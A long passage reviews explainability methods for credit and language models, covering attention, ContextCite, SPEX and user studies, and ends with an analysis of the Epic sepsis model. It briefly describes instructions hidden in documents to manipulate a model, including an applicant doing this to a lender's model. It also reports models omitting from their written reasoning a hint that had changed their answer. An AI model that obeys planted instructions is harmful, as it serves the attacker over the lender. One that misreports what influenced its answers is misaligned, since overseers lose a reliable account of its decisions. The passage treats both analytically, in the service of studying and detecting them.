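The tester has to replace a deleted income with another value. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that such replacements can create inputs unlike the model's training data. If the score then falls, the tester can't tell whether the income mattered or the model reacted to a strange combination of values. An explanation method that tests the model on similar combinations may do well in the deletion test because it measures the same reaction.

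Hooker and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". They removed the parts of images that a method rated most important, retrained the model on the altered images and measured the loss of accuracy. Retraining lets the model adapt to the gaps. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair*, many popular methods did no better in this test than choosing parts at random.

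However, the retrained model may rely on different features from the original. If a vendor's model uses income and the tester removes it, a retrained model can use the debt ratio instead and remain almost as accurate. Income would then look unimportant, even though the original model depended on it heavily. ROAR is therefore better at showing which information is hard to replace than at checking an explanation of one deployed model. A lender also can't run it without the training data.

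## Language models: attention weights and tests that remove text

Most of the models discussed so far take a fixed list of features, such as income and age. A language model takes text, so anyone explaining its output must first decide whether a feature is a word, a sentence or a whole document. *Shapley in Context* (2026) names credit scoring and fraud detection as areas where language models can turn written information about customers into a measure of risk. Suppose a lender asks applicants to explain late payments in a letter, and a vendor's language model rates each letter from 0 to 1, with higher ratings for lower risk.

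If the vendor provides the model's attention weights, the lender can look at those. Otherwise, it can remove parts of the letter and see how the rating changes.

### How attention works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens and represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from one token's representation to another's.

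A head calculates three further vectors from each representation. Roughly speaking, the query describes what information would be useful at this position, the key describes what kind of information the position holds, and the value is the information it passes on. To update token i, the head multiplies its query with the keys of all tokens that it has access to, which in chat models are token i itself and the ones before it. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1:

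αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. If the scaled products for three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The model multiplies this output by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's representation. A separate network in the same layer then processes each token's representation individually.

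### Why a large weight can mean little

An attention heat map shows only the weights α, but each token contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector v. A token with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. A token with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, more than five times as long.

This mismatch is common in practice. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, whatever it is, and Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. The weights have to add up to 1, so a head with no good match still has to put its weight somewhere. Sinks usually have short value vectors, so the weight they receive adds little to the head's output. They still serve a purpose, because predictions on long texts became much worse when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first tokens from the model's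 memory. But a heat map that highlights the first word of an applicant's letter gives no information about the letter's content.

Different weights can also produce the same output. If three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. A heat map of the first set would show the middle token as the least important, and a heat map of the second would show it as the most important.

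After the first layer, it is also unclear which word a weight refers to. If the letter contains "I have never missed a payment", the representation at "payment" soon includes information from "never" and "missed", so a large weight on "payment" in a later layer may reflect any of the three words. Even a small open model such as Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 1,024 attention weights to choose from for every pair of tokens.

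### The debate of 2019

Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) was among the first papers to test whether attention heat maps explain a model's output. The models they tested were much simpler than today's. Most consisted of a recurrent network that processed the text word by word in both directions, followed by a single attention layer.

Jain and Wallace first compared the attention ranking of the words with two other rankings, one based on gradients and one based on how much the output changed when each word was deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. For movie reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, which means that the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs. For messages about hockey and baseball, it was only about 0.1.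 When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes every word separately, τ for the movie reviews rose to 0.65, so the low agreement was probably due in large part to the recurrent network mixing information between words.

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained model but overwrote its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of the original. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", yet the model still rated the review 0.01. They concluded that attention doesn't explain to users why a model made its prediction. They found exceptions, however. When a model detected diabetes in hospital records, its prediction usually depended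 on a few telling words, and moving the weights away from them changed the result.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer after any mixing has taken place. They set some weights to zero, scaled up the rest and checked whether the model's decision changed. In models that assign attention weights to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the decision.

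They then removed inputs one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention in some texts and more in others, but the first group was at least 1.6 times as large. In models without mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which fits Jain and Wallace's result.

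Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two objections to overwriting attention weights. First, a model learns these weights together with its other parts, so inserting weights by hand creates a combination the model would never produce. Second, another explanation does not make the original one false.

They also pointed out that some of the tasks didn't need attention at all. When they forced all weights to be equal, the F1 score, which counts both false alarms and missed cases, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Unsurprisingly, changing the weights in such a model has little effect. On the diabetes records, however, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

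Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while using attention as different as possible, rather than overwriting weights for one text at a time. This worked, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then tested whether various sets of weights helped a very simple network that processed each word separately.

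| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the second model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped more than the second model's on three of the four tasks, so they contain information about which words are useful. But a word can be useful for recognizing diabetes even if the original model didn't rely on it. Comparing the two models doesn't show whether it did, because each model's attention weights could describe that model correctly.

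Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, questioned even its value as a plausible explanation. They chose tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, but still found in experiments with people that it was unsuitable for increasing trust in a model.

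### Corrections to raw attention

Transformers have many attention layers, so the problem of mixing is worse than in the models of 2019. Researchers have proposed several corrections.

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues introduced value-weighted attention, which replaces the weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the vector αᵢⱼvⱼ after a learned matrix has transformed it. This gives lower scores to attention sinks, which have large weights but short value vectors. It doesn't show whether later layers use the information, or whether two long vectors point in opposite directions and cancel out.

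Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in the same year, tracks the mixing. It averages the heads in each layer, adds the part of the representation that each token keeps, and multiplies the results across layers. Suppose a text has two tokens, and in each of two layers the second token takes 40% of its new representation from the first and keeps 60%. After two layers, 64% of the second token's representation comes from the first (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4). Rollout ignores the value vectors and treats all heads as equally important.

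Relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. At each step, it divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

In this formula, xᵢ is an input and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects it to unit j. If two inputs contribute 0.5 and 0.09 to a unit, they receive 85% and 15% of its relevance. Unlike the other two corrections, this method includes the networks between the attention layers. It needs special rules for softmax because softmax is not a simple sum. Achtibat and colleagues published such rules in 2024 and reported that their attributions for several large models were more faithful than those from earlier methods.

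Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let data decide which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives every head a coefficient θ and calculates the influence of a passage s as

w(s) = Σ θₕ · aₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers, and aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to the passage while the model writes its response. To learn the coefficients, they removed random parts of 2,000 texts, 32 times each, and measured how much less likely the original response became. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes.

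This turns the 2019 question into a measurable one: whether attention can predict the effect of removing text. A plain average over all heads predicted this fairly well for some models but poorly for Phi-3.5-mini. For all three models tested, AT2 predicted it about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. Its coefficients also worked on tasks it wasn't trained on. AT2 succeeded in part because heads differ greatly. When a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football match, one head gave large weights to the distances of the three field goals, while others highlighted unrelated words.

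Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, the same number needed to explain 2,000 texts with 32 removals each. After that, each explanation takes less computation than one run, which makes the method attractive for a vendor that explains thousands of decisions a day. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends learned attribution to a model's internal representations and weights.

### Removing text and comparing responses

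Commercial providers of closed models do not normally give customers the attention weights. Customers send text through an API and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of its words, so they can explain a response only by changing their input and sending it again.

The simplest method removes one part of the text at a time, but it fails when the letter repeats itself. If the applicant mentions her steady job twice, removing either sentence alone doesn't change the output, so both appear irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this because they also include the effect of removing each sentence when the other is already missing.

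*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) applies this idea to prompts, treating each token or short piece of text as a feature. It removes different combinations of tokens, collects a new response each time and compares it with the original. It measures the similarity of the two responses by counting the words they share, giving rare words more weight. A token's attribution is the average similarity for prompts that include it minus the average for prompts that leave it out.

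Comparing answers by the words they share could make the most important change look small, because "The applicant is a good risk" and "The applicant is not a good risk" share nearly all their words. A plain difference between averages also isn't a Shapley value when there are more than two tokens, because Shapley's formula weights the combinations of tokens by their size.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether these received less importance than the original words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.017 for a method that assigned importance at random. A random method should show no gap on average, so about half of TokenSHAP's result may come from noise or a flaw in the test. TokenSHAP also needs at least one model call per token, and its estimates became clearly more accurate only when it tried at least 40% of all token combinations.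 Reaching 40% takes about 400 calls for ten tokens and more than 400,000 for twenty.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of calls by using sentences as features. It creates at least 32 altered versions of the documents given to the model, each with about half of the sentences randomly removed. For each version, it measures the probability that the model would still produce the original response, without generating a new one. Like LIME, it then fits a linear surrogate, here to the log-odds of that probability. The fit uses Lasso, which helps because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 altered versions were enough for a text with 98 sentences.

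In tests with two open models, ContextCite with 32 versions matched or beat the alternatives, including gradients and average attention. Removing the sentences it ranked highest made the original response much less likely. The researchers also hid instructions in the documents to manipulate the model, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. An applicant could try the same on a lender, so finding hidden instructions may be as valuable as explaining refusals.

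ContextCite finds the text that led the model to make a statement, but that text does not always support the statement. If the model writes that the applicant lost her job in May, the top-ranked sentence might be about her brother's job, showing the lender that the model had misread the text. A list of supporting passages would not reveal the misreading, because no passage supports the statement.

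A customer can use ContextCite only if the service reports the probability of a response the customer supplies. If the service reports probabilities only for the words it generates, a lender can instead ask for a one-word answer, such as "approve" or "refuse", and measure the probability of that word.

### When words matter together

Methods that give each word a single number have trouble with phrases such as "never missed a payment". Suppose the vendor's model gives the following ratings to a letter with and without two of its words.

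| Words kept | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.5 |
| "never" only | 0.4 |
| "missed" only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

The Shapley values are 0.25 for "never" and 0.05 for "missed". The positive value for "missed" is hard to interpret, since the word alone lowers the rating from 0.5 to 0.2. A description with a separate term for the pair is clearer: −0.1 for "never", −0.3 for "missed" and +0.7 when both appear.

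With 100 words, there are 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, so testing every group is not an option. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, start from the observation that only a few groups usually matter. They write the model's output as a sum with one coefficient F for each group of words:

f(m) = Σₖ (−1)^⟨m,k⟩ F(k)

Here m records which words are present, k is a group of words, and ⟨m,k⟩ is the number of words in the group that are present. In the example, the coefficient is 0.175 for the pair, −0.125 for "never" and −0.025 for "missed".

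SPEX finds the large coefficients by masking words in patterns taken from error-correcting codes, rather than at random. Phones and disks use these codes to recover a message from a noisy signal. Each set of masks adds many coefficients together. If only one of them is large, its sign changes from mask to mask in a pattern that identifies the group.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the method's formula predicted the output for 10,000 new random masks, and it did up to 20% better than methods without interactions. SHAP did particularly badly on long texts, where its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. Part of this gap comes from the test, because random masks hide about half of the words, while SHAP gives extra weight to versions with nearly all or nearly none of the words hidden. Predictions for letters with half of their words missing are also of little use to a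 lender.

For questions that require facts from several sentences, SPEX often picked the sentences that people had marked as necessary. This agreement is evidence of plausibility more than faithfulness. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) adds that the annotators marked a flat set of words, which doesn't match the combinations that SPEX reports, and that tests have covered only a few datasets.

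Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on a closed model, GPT-4o mini. They changed the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". According to SPEX, these words pushed towards the wrong answer in combination with "pulling" and "lever", as if the model was responding to the original problem. This is only one example, but it suggests the simple test of replacing the familiar words and asking again.

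The main drawback of SPEX is that it needs many calls to the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so the researchers trained them to predict the language model's output on masked texts, then extracted the interactions from the trees. ProxySPEX was as faithful as SPEX with about a tenth of the calls.

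| Method | Calls for a text with 100 parts |
| --- | --- |
| Leaving out one part at a time | 101 |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256, plus the original response |
| ProxySPEX | About 1,300 to 5,300 |
| SPEX | About 20,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | About 10³⁰ |

### Random outputs, hidden instructions and new versions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same letter can receive different responses. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that this undermines Shapley's axioms. Shapley's formula uses the score of each partial text twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel out when the attributions are added up. If the software calls the model again for each use, the two scores may differ and fail to cancel. In the example with "never missed", suppose the text with only "never" is rated 0.4 on the first call and 0.5 on the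 second. The attributions are then 0.25 and 0, which add up to 0.25 instead of the 0.3 they should explain.

The software can store and reuse each response, which restores the axioms and cuts an exact calculation with ten features from 10,240 calls to 1,024. But reuse hides the randomness, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may come to think the model is more predictable than it is. A lender could instead average several ratings of each partial text, reuse the averages and report how much the ratings varied.

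Testing the effect of removing text takes many calls if the service returns only a decision. Suppose the model approves a letter about half of the time, and the lender wants to know whether removing a sentence changes that rate. With 200 calls for each version, the difference between the two approval rates still has a standard error of five percentage points.

Naudot and colleagues also tested shortcuts on GPT-4.1-mini, which had to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. When they left out one symptom at a time, the results varied in how closely they matched the full calculation. A version that tried all combinations within a sliding window of three neighbouring symptoms matched it more consistently, and the computation it needed grew only in proportion to the length of the list. The full calculation's results also varied randomly, so part of the disagreement was noise.

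*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) adapts LIME to prompts and applies it to GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The evidence on repeatability is thin. It includes a stability test with ten prompts and a consistency test with one, "What is the meaning of life?"

The lender usually can't see the vendor's own instructions to the model, known as the system prompt, so it can't test the effect of removing parts of them. Suppose they include a rule to rate any letter that mentions gambling below 0.3. The lender can discover that the word "gambling" lowers the rating, but not whether the rule or the model's training is responsible. The difference matters if the lender wants the vendor to fix the problem, because deleting a rule is easier than retraining a model.

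The vendor may also replace the model without telling its customers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found large changes on some tasks. An explanation that the lender produces a month after a refusal may therefore describe a different model from the one that rated the letter. Even the calls for a single explanation could go to two different versions. To guard against this, the lender can make all the calls soon after the decision, store the responses, and send the unaltered letter at the beginning and the end. If the letter's rating has shifted by more than the usual random variation, the explanation is unreliable.

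### An open model as a stand-in

A lender might avoid these costs by explaining an open model that gives similar ratings. The lender could then run thousands of removals on its own computers, or use AT2. *AttriBoT* (2024) studies a related shortcut, using a smaller language model in place of a larger one to speed up attribution. In one variant, the small model selects a fraction of the passages for further testing. Using a smaller model or selecting fewer passages saved more time but made the attributions less faithful.

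Those researchers could compare the results with the larger model's own results. When a lender's vendor keeps its model closed, similar ratings from another model are weak evidence that the two models produced them for similar reasons. In Thackshanaramana's experiments on tabular data, models that put the same people in the same class often ranked the features differently, and two language models from different companies have even less in common than those models did.

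The stand-in is still useful for deciding what to test. If it ranks three sentences of a letter highest, the lender can remove them, send the letter to the vendor's service and compare the change in the rating with the change from removing three random sentences. This takes only a few dozen calls, even with some repetition. If the rating hardly changes, either the stand-in's explanation doesn't apply to the vendor's model or other sentences contain the same information.

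### Asking the model for its reasons

The easiest method is to ask the language model why it gave its rating. The answer is more generated text and, as Kang and colleagues note, has the same limitations as any other output. Horovicz and Goldshmidt included a version of this in their test with random words, asking Llama 3 to score how important each word was. The gap between its scores for real and inserted words was 0.019, barely above the 0.017 for random scores.

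Models that write out their reasoning before they answer don't reliably disclose what influenced the answer either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Similarly, a model could cite an applicant's missed payments when the address at the top of her letter had lowered the rating. Cohen-Wang and colleagues have shown that AT2 can treat the sentences of a model's written reasoning as features and estimate which of them influenced the final answer. This can reveal that a stated reason made no difference, but it can't find a reason that the model never wrote down. The lender has to change the address and send the letter again to find out whether the address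 mattered.

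## Studies of people who use explanations

An explanation can be faithful and stable without helping the person who reads it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people understand a model, predict its output, correct its mistakes and distrust it when they should. Many studies only ask participants how much they trust the model or how clear they find the explanation. These ratings are easier to collect, but people can feel well informed without making better decisions.

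### Data scientists who misread the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched eleven data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), whose charts show the model's own curves. The researchers had added common problems to the data and asked a question about each. They counted a problem as noticed if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or wanted more tests.

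| Problem | Noticed by (out of 11) |
| --- | --- |
| The model learned from 1994 data and may not work today | 10 |
| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 |
| Some high earners have a false age of 38 | 4 |
| Two features both record education | 3 |
| Working hours are in arbitrary bands | 3 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 |

The false ages are a form of leaked data, because they let the model use an age of 38 as a sign of high income. The charts showed a spike at that age. One participant commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts 5.6 out of 7.

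Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered it ready. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in the chart for a single prediction meant, and more than half didn't understand them at all.

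People with GAM charts read them more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP charts did. The comparison is imperfect because SHAP explained a different type of model. More seriously, nobody worked without a tool, so the study can't show whether the charts helped or hindered the search for problems. It also predates chatbots that can explain a chart on request, so the figures may not describe data scientists today.

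Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily make people better at judging it. Kaur and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants found models with few features easier to predict, but were no more or less willing to follow them. Seeing too much of a model's workings could also make people follow its mistakes, because the extra information overwhelmed them.

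### Researchers who treat attributions as facts about the world

People can also read a chart correctly and then mistake what it shows about the model for a fact about the world.

Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, looked for this mistake in 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They found that 42% clearly treated the explanations as findings about the data, and another 15% used ambiguous language. One paper, for example, used SHAP to advise on which smartphone features customers prefer. Leading journals published 73% of the 150 papers and 76% of those with clear misuse, so their reviewers don't seem to have caught it.

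These percentages depend on how Ragodos and colleagues interpreted the wording. One of their sample phrases refers to the "relative importance" of features "in predicting" an outcome, which could fairly describe a model. The 150 papers also weren't a random sample.

To show how the mistake can mislead, they simulated 5,000 loan applications with a known approval rule and trained a neural network that predicted the decisions with 86% accuracy. For a married applicant called John, SHAP gave marriage a negative attribution, although the true rule slightly favoured married people. It also ranked missed payments first, but credit score had the largest effect in the rule.

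The ranking may still explain John's prediction well. He had missed no payments, while the average applicant had missed about 12, so this could be what set him apart most. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using attributions to suggest hypotheses and testing them by other means. Averaging explanations over several accurate models brought them closer to the true effects, but combining SHAP with LIME didn't help.

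### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model relies on the wrong information. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

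Each participant diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the researchers used deliberately biased models. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heat maps of the areas of the X-ray that the model had used.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, reports the changes from that baseline, here in percentage points:

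| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps therefore recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, which was not a statistically significant difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps clearly highlighted irrelevant areas outside the lungs, such as bones, whose density is related to age. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

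The participants were younger than average and took part in an online survey, where their mistakes harmed nobody. A heat map also shows only where a model found information, so the clinicians had to work out for themselves that bones were a sign of age. A SHAP chart with "age" at the top would have been easier to understand, but the experiment doesn't show how clinicians would have responded to one.

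Other medical studies are more encouraging. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. In some studies, though, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

### Decisions with and without explanations

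A study of how explanations affect decisions has to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. Otherwise, it can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with a right answer. People with both a prediction and an explanation did better than people without any AI by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with only a prediction by just 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of people with only a prediction.

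Even 0.09 may be too high, because the gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Attributions did slightly better than counterfactuals and examples, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

A small gain in accuracy also doesn't show that people got better at judging the model's advice. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases and people must answer yes or no. If explanations make them accept its answer 5 percentage points more often, both when it is right and when it is wrong, their accuracy rises by 3 points (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5), but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

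People can also trust AI too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a review by Hemmer and colleagues which found that people ignored good AI advice more often than they relied too much on AI, although this varied with the setting.

Haag left out studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition can affect results in the next. Two such studies are still useful because they tested experts. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and finally with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat map, but the second increase was not statistically significant and could be due to practice.

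The other study is closer to a lender's work. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, to review cases from credit, fraud and other datasets and decide whether each was a risk. They saw the model's score, usually with a bar chart of Shapley values and the main reasons in words. The researchers compared eight versions of Shapley values against the score alone, over 3,735 reviews in random order.

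None of the eight versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Computer measures of faithfulness were also poor at predicting which explanations people would find clear. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see the extra confidence as a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It doesn't prove that bias, because people can feel surer of a decision they would have made anyway. The study had only 37 participants, so it could have missed a small improvement in accuracy. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has little to gain from a finding that explanations didn't help.

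*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance compared with showing them the model's confidence in its prediction. A vendor may be able to provide that confidence level, which is simpler than an explanation.

### Liking an explanation and being influenced by it

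Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared doctors' opinions of explanations with what they prescribed. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients described on a screen. For some patients, the doctors saw the doses an AI system recommended, with or without a list of the most important features.

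The recommendation alone changed the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and adding an explanation made the average change 85. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely than those who found them useless. There was no agreed correct dose, so the experiment measured how much the recommendations influenced doctors and can't show whether patients would have been better off.

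This is a reason to be cautious about studies that rely on opinions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), heart specialists and other clinicians strongly supported SHAP charts. One liked that the top feature "matches what I would have guessed", and so was judging the chart's plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Another said they didn't know what a SHAP value was, although most found the chart intuitive after a short explanation.

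*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) followed 156 nurses whose hospital used an AI system to plan their shifts. Nurses who looked at the SHAP explanations more often were more satisfied, but the researchers didn't test whether the nurses understood them. Nurses who were already satisfied may also have been more willing to look. Explanations could still be worth having if they reduce arguments about shifts, but the study doesn't show that nurses would notice an unfair schedule.

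### Where explanations helped

Explanations seem most useful when people are bad at the task on their own. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which participants tried to recognize deceptive texts. Without explanations they did little better than guessing, and all three types of explanation tested improved their accuracy. The paper recommends testing people without explanations first, to find out what information they lack. A lender could do this with its loan officers before paying for explanations.

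*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025) found that people without medical training interpreted radiology reports more accurately when they had explanations. The study measured the accuracy of a group's majority answer, so the benefit for one person reading alone may be different.

Some positive results provide little evidence that explanations help people catch an AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that made clinicians agree with the advice more often, even a persuasive but false explanation, would have improved their accuracy.

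The paper that introduced LIME has better evidence that explanations can expose a flawed model. The researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. No comparison group looked at the predictions a second time without explanations, but a second look alone is unlikely to account for such a large change.

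Jabbour's heat maps also highlighted plainly irrelevant areas, yet most of the harm remained. One likely reason is that the students were judging the classifier, whereas the clinicians were diagnosing a patient. The students also knew how such models can go wrong. If this explains the difference, a lender would benefit more from having a few trained reviewers look for faults in explanations before it buys a model than from showing loan officers an explanation with every score. The reviewers would still miss some faults, as most of Kaur's data scientists missed the false ages even though one question was about age.

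## Bought models in use: cases from hospitals, courts, lending and hiring

UK financial firms buy more than half of the AI systems they consider most important. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Third parties supplied 39% of the firms' AI systems and 53% of those the firms classed as highly material, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Two years earlier, the figures were 33% and 35%, though the regulators warn that the two surveys covered different firms.

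In a survey reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the vendors' own assurances about safety. These figures are self-reported, and only about 100 firms answered every question.

In the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 81% of the firms that used AI used some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values. Yet 46% of firms only partly understood their AI, largely because of third-party models, and 34% fully understood it. The survey didn't cover whether firms applied Shapley values to models they had bought. Much of the Shapley use was probably on models the firms had built themselves, because boosted decision trees were the most common type of model and fast tree SHAP requires the model file.

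### A sepsis alarm that missed two-thirds of cases

Epic Systems sells patient-record software that includes a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. More than half of US hospitals use the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic told customers that its sepsis model had an area under the curve of between 0.76 and 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened during 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an area of 0.63.

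| | Hospital stays |
| --- | --- |
| All | 38,455 |
| The patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| The model raised an alarm | 6,971 |
| Alarm and sepsis | 843 |
| Alarm and sepsis, and the patient had not received antibiotics promptly | 183 |

The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight alarms were false. An alarm was most likely to help the 183 patients in the last row, because staff were already treating the others.

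Epic and the researchers had measured different things. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, and an alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals need to tune the model before using it and that their administrators could see the full formula.

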